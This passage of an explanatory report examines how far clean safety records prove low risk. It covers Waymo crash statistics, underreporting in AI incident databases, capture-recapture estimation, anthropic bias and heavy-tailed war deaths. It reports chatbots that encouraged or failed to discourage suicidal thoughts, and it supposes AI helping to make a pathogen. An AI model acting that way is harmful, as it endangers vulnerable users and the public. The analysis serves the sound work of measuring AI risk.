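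The study's mileage data came from Waymo, so it was not fully independent. No federal rule requires companies to report mileage, and Waymo's competitors publish little or none, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

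### Deaths alone

Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the end of March 2026. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour ran into a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and killed someone in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo, according to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026). Eight months later, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcycle hit the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. According to the federal filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the rider fell into the road. Another vehicle then struck the rider, who later died.

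Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymos by late August and noted that nobody considered the Waymo at fault in any of them. These collisions still belong in the count because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong.

That benchmark has to count crashes in the same way as Waymo's record. When two cars from the general population collide, crash statistics count one crash and the miles driven by both cars. When a Waymo collides with someone else's car, Waymo's record also counts one crash, but only the Waymo's miles. As Waymo points out, the fair comparison is therefore the number of vehicles involved in crashes per mile. National figures for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

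According to the tables in *Rise of the machines*, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have about six in 271.3 million miles, but they would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. (The third collision may fall outside the 271.3 million miles.) The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles with two fatal crashes and 2.9 with three. Both bounds are above the human rate, so the data favour Waymo but do not establish that its rate is lower.

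This benchmark is rough because it covers whole urban areas and includes faster roads than Waymo's cars usually take. Waymo reports no separate result for deaths and says it has not driven far enough for one. With only three fatal crashes, the upper bound would drop below this benchmark's human rate after about 350 million miles. Each additional fatal crash would add more than 60 million miles to that distance.

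Deaths have probably fallen by less than the 95% drop in serious injuries. If deaths had also fallen by 95%, Waymo's cars should have been in about 0.3 fatal crashes, and the chance of two or more would have been only 4%. A likely reason for the difference is that the cars avoid most of the crashes they could cause or prevent, and the remaining crashes include extreme events such as the one with the 98-mile-per-hour Tesla. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. If the mix of causes has changed in this way, we can't reliably estimate how much a severe harm has fallen from the drop in a milder one.

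### Three crashes and a retraction

In July 2026 a transportation research programme at Hunter College in New York, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, published a report with the advocacy group Open Plans. They argued that robotaxis should be compared with taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, because they would replace those drivers. The summary in Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* reported that Waymo had "a significantly higher rate" of crashes with a death or serious injury. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported that the rate was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet.

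The underlying numbers appear in a critique in the magazine City Journal. Waymo's cars had been in 3 such crashes over 220 million miles nationwide, and New York's for-hire vehicles had been in 16 over 1.75 billion miles. If the two fleets had been equally safe, Waymo would have had three or more of the 19 crashes about 36% of the time. One of the three was the San Francisco crash, in which the Waymo was standing empty at a red light. Without that crash, the two rates would have been nearly the same.

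The researchers knew the data were thin. Their published intervals overlapped widely, and they wrote that they could not rule out a comparable rate for Waymo. Kelly McGuinness, a co-author, said the companies' safety claims were weak because the cars "just haven't driven enough", an objection that applied at least as much to the report's own headline.

The comparison had a larger error, because the taxi regulator counted only critical injuries, which are life-threatening or likely to disable someone permanently. That is much narrower than the usual meaning of "serious". City Journal pointed out that the for-hire fleet had 16 serious or fatal crashes, of which 15 were fatal. Among all vehicles in the city, there were about 13 serious or fatal crashes for every fatal one. At that ratio, the for-hire fleet would have had about 190 such crashes instead of 16, and a rate eight times Waymo's.

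The researchers retracted the analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. Their revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. If the revision still counted three Waymo crashes, the estimated rate based on those crashes went from 50% above the for-hire fleet's in July to 87% below it in August. The new estimate is much better founded because it implies about 23 expected crashes instead of two, but its interval is still wide, from a reduction of about 62% to one of 97%.

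### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has objected to Waymo's claim that it is already saving lives. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when the company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, he calculated that Waymo would need 300 million miles without a death to match average human drivers. At that pace, this would take about 20 years. Waymo now drives more than ten times as far each week and has nearly covered that distance, but its cars have been involved in a fatal crash, so his objection still holds for deaths.

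Waymo's main evidence on deaths comes from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results suggest that the cars can prevent deaths, but the results depend on the simulation being realistic and cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

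Koopman also points out that his calculation assumes software updates never introduce a new defect, which is "not how things work in the real world". The 271.3 million miles span many versions of the software. Waymo replies that splitting the record by version would leave too little data for each, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it tests every new version before release.

In the most recent data, from the end of March to the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles. Human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes over that distance. The hub recorded no new ones for Waymo, leaving its total at three. By the rule of three, Waymo's rate in that quarter was at most 37% of the human rate, with 95% confidence, assuming no police reports were still outstanding. The fleet now drives enough miles for a big rise in serious crashes to show up within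 a few months, but a defect that appears once in a billion miles could go unnoticed for many such quarters.

He also complains that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It has better evidence on old cars, from a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. If a stricter benchmark halved the expected number of serious crashes to 29, three crashes would still indicate a reduction of at least 70%.

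In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) argued in January that nobody yet knew the answer. The answer is now known for serious injuries on ordinary streets in Waymo's main cities, but still not for deaths, for freeways, or for companies that don't disclose their mileage.

### What a general-purpose AI system lacks

None of this evidence covers a catastrophe caused by the fleet as a whole. Kalra and Paddock listed cyberattacks among the new risks of automated vehicles, and Schwartz has co-written a novel in which terrorists hijack them and kill thousands of people. Such an attack could hit every car at once, so the miles are not independent tests of it. If we count years instead of miles, Waymo's roughly six years of public service without such a catastrophe put the upper bound on the risk at 39% a year.

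Most of the conditions that made the count of serious injuries possible are absent for a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to laboratory work. A mile driven by a robotaxi is nearly equivalent to a mile driven by a human on the same street. Chatbot conversations are not comparable in this way, so an analyst would need to know how many concerned, say, drug doses or dangerous pathogens.

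Waymo can also keep its cars off freeways until it has reason to trust them there, so its future driving resembles its past driving. A chatbot, by contrast, can get a new kind of task from its users on the day of its release. A robotaxi's sensors also record a collision as it happens, whereas a chatbot's developer may never learn what a user did with the chatbot's advice.

Parts of the method would carry over to narrow uses of AI. A hospital that lets an AI system draft prescriptions could count the drafts, have pharmacists record the dangerous errors, and compare the error rate with that of its doctors. These errors are common enough that a few thousand drafts would be enough to detect a large difference.

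For catastrophes, the human benchmark is itself close to zero. At the crash rate of human drivers in its cities, Waymo would have had an expected 58 serious crashes, which left plenty of room to do better. Suppose that people without AI would cause a pandemic with an engineered pathogen once a century on average. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate with AI is no higher would take about 300 years without such a pandemic.

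## Incidents missing from the record

The rule of three treats an unrecorded incident as one that never happened. This matters little for serious robotaxi crashes, which are hard to miss, but harm from a chatbot's bad advice is recorded only if someone notices it, connects it to the chatbot and reports it. The reporting probability, r, is the chance that an incident is recorded, given that it occurred.

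### What missing reports do to the bound

Suppose that each use causes an incident with probability p, and that each incident independently has a probability r of entering the record. A use then adds an incident to the record with probability rp, and n uses leave the record clean with probability (1 − rp)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, as before, gives rp ≈ 3/n, so the upper bound on the true rate is

p ≈ 3/(rn).

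In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system drafts 60,000 prescriptions in a year, and staff report no serious harm from any of them. If staff report every case, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000. Reviewers then check patient files from before the system arrived and find 50 serious harms from prescriptions, of which staff had reported 10. With a reporting rate r of 20%, the bound rises to 1 in 4,000. At that rate, there would have been about 15 serious harms during the year, all unreported.

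The 20% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 50 cases. An exact calculation shows that r could be as low as 10%. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error for r and another 2.5% for the count of harms (which turns the 3 into 3.7), the bound becomes 3.7/(0.10 × 60,000), or about 1 in 1,600, which is twelve times the hospital's original bound. This bound also assumes that staff report the AI system's errors as often as they used to report the doctors' errors.

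The incident record limits only the product rp, so it gives no upper bound on p if nobody has measured r. A system that harms one user in ten can leave the same clean record as a harmless one if there is almost no chance that anyone reports the harm. More use does not solve this, because ten times as many uses with a tenth of the reporting rate gives the same bound on p.

If the probability that an incident gets reported is unknown, the true incident rate could be high, but the uncertainty isn't evidence that it is. The true number of incidents is at least the number correctly recorded, so a lower confidence bound remains valid however many reports are missing. An incomplete record can therefore show that a system is too dangerous, but showing that it is safe enough also requires an estimate of how incomplete the record is.

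### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public database as a funnel. An incident can drop out because nobody notices the harm, nobody connects it to AI, those who know do not disclose it, or the record-keeper does not collect what they disclose.

One of their examples of unnoticed harm is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern. (Harm that has not appeared yet is also missing from the record, but better reporting would not add it.)

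Connecting a harm to its cause is often harder than noticing it. A coroner can record a suicide without learning that the person had spent months talking to a chatbot. People also blame the wrong cause. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a review of a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, describes a trial in which investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment. Three of those five patients had received a placebo. A recorded count is a minimum unless it includes false attributions like these.

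People who know about an incident may keep it to themselves, and developers hold much of the relevant information. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had published no equivalent figure for its Gemini chatbot as of May 2026. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities but do not require anyone to publish the reports. In medicine, *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that a reaction recognised at the bedside may never reach the national monitoring system.

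Finally, a public incident can be missing from the database. A newspaper may report it in a language none of the contributors read, or the editors may decide it does not fit their definition.

These losses multiply. If each of the four obstacles lets through half of the incidents that reach it, only about 6% get into the record, and the upper bound after a clean record is 16 times what the rule of three gives. The losses can also change over time. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites the group's earlier finding that underreporting is strongly related to what health professionals know and believe about it. A training course or a scandal could therefore change the number of reports even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

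### Crashes and drug reactions

Researchers have measured r in fields where a second, more thorough source exists. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) combines police records with a household survey and insurance data to estimate that police reports omit 31.9% of US road crashes with injuries and 59.7% of those that only damage property.

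Published figures for the unreported share of property-damage crashes vary. The household survey alone put it at 35.8%. Blincoe and colleagues used a higher figure because insurers had received far more claims than the survey implied. Their figure also includes crashes that drivers reported but police did not write up because the damage was below a legal threshold, which ranged from a few hundred dollars in some states to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Waymo's safety page cites their study for 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The 69.7% is probably a misprint for 59.7%.

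More severe injuries are much less likely to go unreported. The unreported share is 34% for people with minor injuries, 27% for moderate ones and 6% for serious ones. Blincoe and colleagues assume it is zero for severe and critical injuries and for deaths, because they believe police hear of virtually every case.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers already allows for the missing injury crashes. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in such crashes would be 74%.

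Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared reactions found through intensive monitoring with those that had reached an official reporting system. The median share unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. These figures understate the problem because they leave out reactions that the intensive monitoring also missed.

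The probability that a case is reported can vary widely, even among severe drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years were reported to the national programme. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

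| Event | Share missing from the official record | Upper bound after a clean record is multiplied by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes, US | 0% (assumed) | 1 | Blincoe and colleagues |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian hospital | 28% | 1.4 | *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* |
| Injury crashes, US | 32% | 1.5 | Blincoe and colleagues |
| Property-damage crashes, US | 60% | 2.5 | Blincoe and colleagues |
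| Particular serious drug reactions, median | 85% | 6.7 | Hazell and Shakir |
| All drug reactions, median | 94% | 17 | Hazell and Shakir |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 96% | 25 | *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* |

An analyst can't apply a figure from this table to AI. Alatawi and colleagues (2017) compared the number of reactions reported to the FDA with the number they expected from drug labels and published studies. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. For some drugs with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a harmful one, the FDA had received more reports than expected, so either the expected total was too low or people were reporting events that the drug had not caused. If r can differ by a factor of thousands among the side effects of one class of drug, a single reporting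 probability for "AI incidents" would mean very little.

### How AI incident databases find their cases

The best-known public records of AI harm rely mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers, who submit articles, court filings and social media posts for human editors to check. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, which produced a list of 1,460 incidents. Just 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the submissions, and most of these contributors submit incidents they happen to read about rather than searching systematically.

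The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Language models sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated material. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some of the difference from the AIID comes from double counting. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can appear as a new incident. It also picks up articles about general trends.

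The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the AIID's incidents with the help of a language model, so it is not an independent count. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the tracker's June 2026 export, which contained 1,498 incidents, each with 30 severity ratings covering ten kinds of harm. An analyst can use these ratings to sort the recorded incidents, but not to recover missing ones.

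The number of incidents found depends heavily on the choice of database. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children from three public collections, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from a repository called AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Part of the gap may reflect which copy they kept when removing duplicates, but anyone who relied on the AIID alone would have seen far fewer incidents.

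A count of incidents based on news reports also depends on what interests journalists. Mengesha and colleagues judge that an incident is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic and new, and if it harms an English-speaking person who complains publicly. The hundredth similar case is less newsworthy than the first, unless a lawsuit or an election has made the subject topical.

The expected number of recorded incidents is the product of exposure, the rate of harm and the probability that a harm is reported. This expected count will triple if chatbot use triples, harm per conversation halves, and press attention doubles the probability of reporting. A reader who sees only the count might wrongly conclude that chatbots have become three times as dangerous.

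News articles don't provide the denominator needed to calculate how often AI incidents occur. A report that a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves doesn't include the number of similar conversations that ended well, and developers seldom publish usage figures detailed enough to work it out. Drug-safety researchers face the same obstacle. Even with German prescription data, *Descriptive analysis of adverse drug reaction reports in children and adolescents* concluded that the frequency of reactions could not be calculated from such reports, because exact exposure and the extent of underreporting were unknown.

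### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then comparing how fast each has grown. They use an incident database only to set a minimum for the harm. The main estimate comes from other available sources, such as surveys or company statistics. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, the analyst should not give an estimate.

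They tested the method on US conversations in which people sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded badly. The researchers scaled those figures to all chatbots in proportion to web traffic. The following table compares their estimates with the database counts.

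| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Instances of harm described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| Separate individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
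| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | About half |

Two entries account for almost all of the rise in the second row. One concerned a statement by OpenAI about its users, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. Neither is evidence that anything happened thousands of times more often in 2025.

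Contrary to the raw counts, the separate estimates suggest that total harm is rising but harm per conversation is falling. That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. In a simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the method gave the same classification in 59% of runs. It could not classify the trend in 32%, and it classified harm per conversation as rising in 10%.

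The estimated levels of harm are less trustworthy than the trend. OpenAI measured how often its models responded badly in conversations it described as challenging, so applying those percentages to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the harmful share in both years. If both years are overstated by about the same factor, the error cancels when one is divided by the other. Mengesha and colleagues rightly see this as an advantage of comparing trends, but an analyst trying to show that the rate of harm is below a limit needs the level itself, which still contains the error.

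The method also works poorly for deliberate harm, because attackers do not disclose their attacks and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify either.

### Counting what two lists both missed

Capture-recapture estimation, which ecologists developed to count animals, offers a way to estimate r without a complete record. Suppose that someone catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A second catch of 100 contains 10 marked fish. If the second catch is a fair sample, then the first catch must have included about a tenth of the fish in the lake, so there are about 1,000. In general, for two lists with n₁ and n₂ entries, of which m appear on both, the estimated total is

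N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Epidemiologists use the same formula with lists of patients. It requires that nobody joins or leaves the population between the two counts, that an analyst can tell when two entries describe the same case, and that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other.

The household survey of road crashes shows how badly the formula can fail when the two lists are not independent. Drivers who do not report damage to the police tend not to report it to their insurer either. For every 1,000 vehicles damaged without injury to their occupants, drivers had told both the police and an insurer about 584, only the police about 58, and only an insurer about 204, which makes 846 on at least one list. An analyst with just the police list (642 vehicles) and the insurance list (788) would estimate a total of 642 × 788 ÷ 584 ≈ 866 and conclude that about 20 were missing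 from both lists, whereas the survey found 153.

AI incident databases are even less independent, because they draw on overlapping news coverage. Suppose 10,000 incidents happen and the news reports 2,000 of them. One database picks up a random half of the reported incidents (1,000), and another picks up a random fifth (400). About 200 will be in both. The formula gives 1,000 × 400 ÷ 200 = 2,000, which is the number of incidents in the news. The other 8,000 had no chance of entering either database, so the overlap contains no information about them.

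Errors in matching push the estimate the other way. If one database lists a single death as three incidents, or describes it so differently that nobody recognises it in the other, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too large. It would be better to use two sources that collect reports of harm in different ways, such as a developer's review of its conversation logs and a hospital's questions to patients on admission. Both would still miss people who run a model on their own computer and never go to hospital.

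### Could a catastrophe go unrecorded?

Underreporting matters less for sudden, visible catastrophes than for minor car crashes and skin rashes. The crash figures support this up to a point, since the share of crashes missing from the record falls as injuries get worse. If an AI system shut down a national power grid for a week, the blackout would certainly be on record. For such events r is close to 1, at least once investigators have found the cause, so the bounds based on years without a catastrophe still hold.

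Incident records are more likely to miss harm that is spread thinly across many people. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors saw those patients, but heart disease is so common that no single case pointed to the drug. Merck withdrew it after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking a placebo. Widely used chatbots that gave slightly wrong medical advice could do comparable damage, and no one is running a similar trial to detect it.

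A catastrophe can also be obvious while its cause remains disputed. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Many virologists therefore suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has established its origin. If a terrorist group used an AI system to help make a pathogen, the outbreak would be widely reported, but the only evidence of the system's role might be in conversation logs that investigators never see.

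Governments can conceal an incident's cause too. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. The outbreak was far smaller than a catastrophe as defined here, and a larger death toll would have been harder to explain away.

Even a moderate loss of reports removes what little the four-year record can show. Suppose a diffuse or disguised catastrophe has a 50% chance of being recognised as caused by AI. If one happened every year, there would still be a 6% chance (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06) of recording none in four years. That is above the 5% cut-off, so the record can't rule out even one such catastrophe a year.

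Other statistics can reveal some harm that incident records miss. An unexplained rise of several million deaths would show up in death registers whether or not anyone suspected AI. Ten thousand extra deaths spread across the world probably would not, because about 60 million people die every year.

### Records that only survivors can read

No one could read a record that included human extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2010) argues that this biases estimates of extinction risk drawn from the past. People can look back only on a history that they survived, so the most destructive kinds of event will seem rarer than they are.

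Suppose that in each of 100 worlds like ours, a huge volcanic eruption had a 50% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 90% chance of killing everyone. On average, 50 worlds would have no eruption, 45 would have one that killed everyone, and 5 would have one that left survivors. Geologists would exist in 55 worlds, but those in only 5 of them, or 9%, would find ash from the eruption, even though it had a 50% chance of happening. If the eruption always killed everyone, no geologist would find any ash. This bias disappears when a catastrophe leaves plenty of survivors, as most of the AI catastrophes discussed here would.

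The argument seems to imply that the absence of extinction by AI since 2022 is no evidence about the risk, because anyone alive to read the record would find no extinction in it, however high the risk was.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim that our survival biases estimates of catastrophic risk in the way that survivorship bias distorts other samples. A familiar thought experiment helps explain why. A prisoner facing a firing squad hears fifty marksmen fire and finds himself alive. He could not have observed anything else, but he still has excellent reason to think they meant to miss, because his survival was likely if they did and almost impossible if they did not. Similarly, a world with a low risk of extinction was more likely to reach 2026 than a world with a high one, so our survival is evidence of lower risk.

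Thomas's conclusion seems right for anyone who updates a degree of belief, because survival is part of what they know. The 95% guarantee of a confidence bound is less secure. If the true probability of extinction were 60% a year, only 2.6% of worlds would last four years, and everyone in them who calculated the 53% bound would be wrong. The method's error rate stays below 5% only if we include the other 97% of worlds, where nobody survives to calculate a bound.

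The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence makes little practical difference for AI so far. Even if it does count, four years of survival only slightly favour a yearly extinction risk of 1% over one of 10%.

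## Heavy-tailed harm: when one event outweighs the rest

Even a complete list of incidents shows only how often harm happens. Expected harm also depends on how bad each incident is:

expected harm = expected number of incidents × average harm per incident.

Suppose a company's AI systems cause 1,000 costly errors in one year and 500 in the next, with the same amount of use. The incident rate has halved, but if the average loss has risen from $3,000 to $11,000, the expected total loss has risen from $3 million to $5.5 million. This could happen if the company fixes the common small errors and customers respond by trusting the systems with larger sums.

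### The tail index

Statisticians often describe the size of losses, wars and disasters with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible harm is m, the probability that an incident causes harm greater than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

The exponent α is the tail index. Multiplying the size by ten divides the probability by 10^α, however large the starting size. Events ten times larger are a hundred times rarer when α is 2, but only ten times rarer when α is 1. A lower tail index therefore means a heavier tail, with very large events making up more of the total.

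Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates heavy tails with human height. If Americans' heights followed a heavy-tailed distribution with the same average as today, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people one by one would find long runs of tiny ones, then a giant who changed the average.

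A Pareto distribution with minimum value m and tail index α has a mean of αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1. The mean is infinite if α is 1 or below, and the variance is infinite if α is 2 or below. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that infinite means can come from ordinary quantities. For example, dividing 1 by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives a result with a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean. Any list of such results has a finite average, but the average never settles as the list grows, because sooner or later a new result exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones.

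In the company example, the two average losses fit Pareto distributions with a minimum loss of $1,000 and tail indices of 1.5 and 1.1. The median loss would rise only from about $1,600 to $1,900, and the second year would have a 78% chance of no loss above $1 million. Without such a loss, the accounts would show half as many errors of about the usual size and no sign that expected harm had nearly doubled.

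### Why the average usually comes out too low

Take a minimum harm of 1 and a tail index of 1.1. The mean is 1.1/0.1 = 11. The share of expected harm that comes from events larger than x is

x^(1 − α) = x^(−0.1),

which is 50% at x = 1,000. The probability that an incident is that large is 1,000^(−1.1), or about 1 in 2,000. Half of all expected harm therefore comes from one incident in 2,000.

A record of 1,000 incidents has about a 61% chance of containing none of these events (0.9995^1,000 ≈ 0.61). Among records without one, the average harm per incident is about 5.5, half the true average of 11. Some records that contain one also have an average below 11. As records get longer, the share that understate the true average approaches 1/α, which is 91% here.

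The other 9% overstate it, sometimes enormously. A single event of size 100,000 would add 100 to the average of a 1,000-incident record. An average calculated just after a disaster may therefore be much too high, while one calculated during a quiet period will probably be too low.

When the variance is finite, four times as much data halves the typical error in the average. With a tail index of 1.1, the variance is infinite, and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data (2^11). The usual margin of error assumes a finite variance, so it can't show how far off the average might be in this case.

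### Estimating the tail

Since the average is so unreliable, statisticians estimate the shape of the tail and work out the average from that. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations. An analyst chooses a high threshold u, counts how often events exceed it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which they do. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

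P(X > u + w, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ. If it is zero, the probability falls off exponentially, and if it is negative, harm has a maximum. The fitted curve gives a probability for events larger than any yet seen, which counting cannot do. (Researchers can apply the same method to the outputs of AI models, where they can generate more data when they need it.)

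For a tail that is close to a pure Pareto, the Hill estimator is simpler. It divides the size of each large event by the threshold, averages the natural logarithms of these ratios, and divides 1 by that average. Three events at 2, 5 and 40 times the threshold have logarithms of 0.69, 1.61 and 3.69, which average 2.0, so the estimated tail index α is 0.5. The logarithms keep the largest event from dominating the average. The standard error is about α divided by the square root of the number of events used.

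Choosing the threshold is a compromise, because a low threshold includes ordinary events that don't follow the tail distribution, while a high one leaves few events to fit. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1% to 5% of observations.

Missing reports distort an estimate of the tail index less than they distort an incident rate. If reports go missing at random, the count falls but the estimated tail index stays about the same. If smaller incidents are more likely to go unreported, as happens with car crashes, the tail looks heavier than it is.

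### Two thousand years of war

War has one of the longest records of any man-made catastrophe. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 331 that killed more than 25,000 and got a shape parameter of about 1.5, which means a tail index of 0.67 and an infinite mean. The result changed little when they randomly removed up to a tenth of these wars.

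Their curve implies that 0.7% of wars above the threshold kill more than 100 million people, which would be about two of the 331 wars in the record. The deadliest, the Second World War, killed about 73 million. If the curve is correct, there was still about a 10% chance that none of the 331 would exceed 100 million, so the data neither confirm nor refute the estimate.

Long gaps between the worst wars are normal. In these data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of having none in sixty years is 52%. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the previous sixty years without such a war were no basis for saying the world had become more peaceful, and that their data did not show the opposite either.

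Clauset used battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to ask how long a peace would have to last to show a change. His results imply a tail index of 0.53 for the 51 largest wars. (He reports 1.53, but his exponent describes the probability density and is higher by one.) A war with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began every six years on average from 1823 to 1939, and about every thirteen years from 1940 to 2003.

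Clauset then simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed. About 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. The quieter pattern would have to continue for another 100 years before he could distinguish it from chance with 95% confidence. Even if no large war happened after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might shorten the wait.

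Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, found signs that wars became less deadly, most likely in 1950. They analysed 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007 and modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths instead of only the extreme tail. Their finding is compatible with Clauset's analysis, which rules out only a dramatic change. But much of their data comes from smaller wars, and a drop in those wars' death tolls is weak evidence about the chance of another world war.

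### Harm has a ceiling

The true average harm must be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive and no incident can cost more than the world owns. Chen and Wang accept that losses are finite but still defend infinite-mean models. They argue that these models often fit real losses better, and that the average of a real sample may not stabilize even if every value in it is finite.

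Suppose, for example, that each incident kills at least one person, that the tail index is 0.7, and that no incident can kill more than 8 billion. The limit makes the average finite, at about 3,100 deaths per incident. But a record of 1,000 incidents has a 94% chance of containing none with more than a million deaths, and the average across such records is only about 145 deaths per incident. If the limit were 800 million instead, the true average would be half as large, but the typical record would look the same.

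Cirillo and Taleb made this correction for war. They set the ceiling at the world's population, then 7.2 billion, and calculated the average from the fitted tail. After they scaled past wars up to today's population, the average for wars with more than 145,000 deaths was 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million from a simple average of the recorded wars. The corrected average was 1.9 to 2.9 times the simple one, depending on the minimum death toll used.

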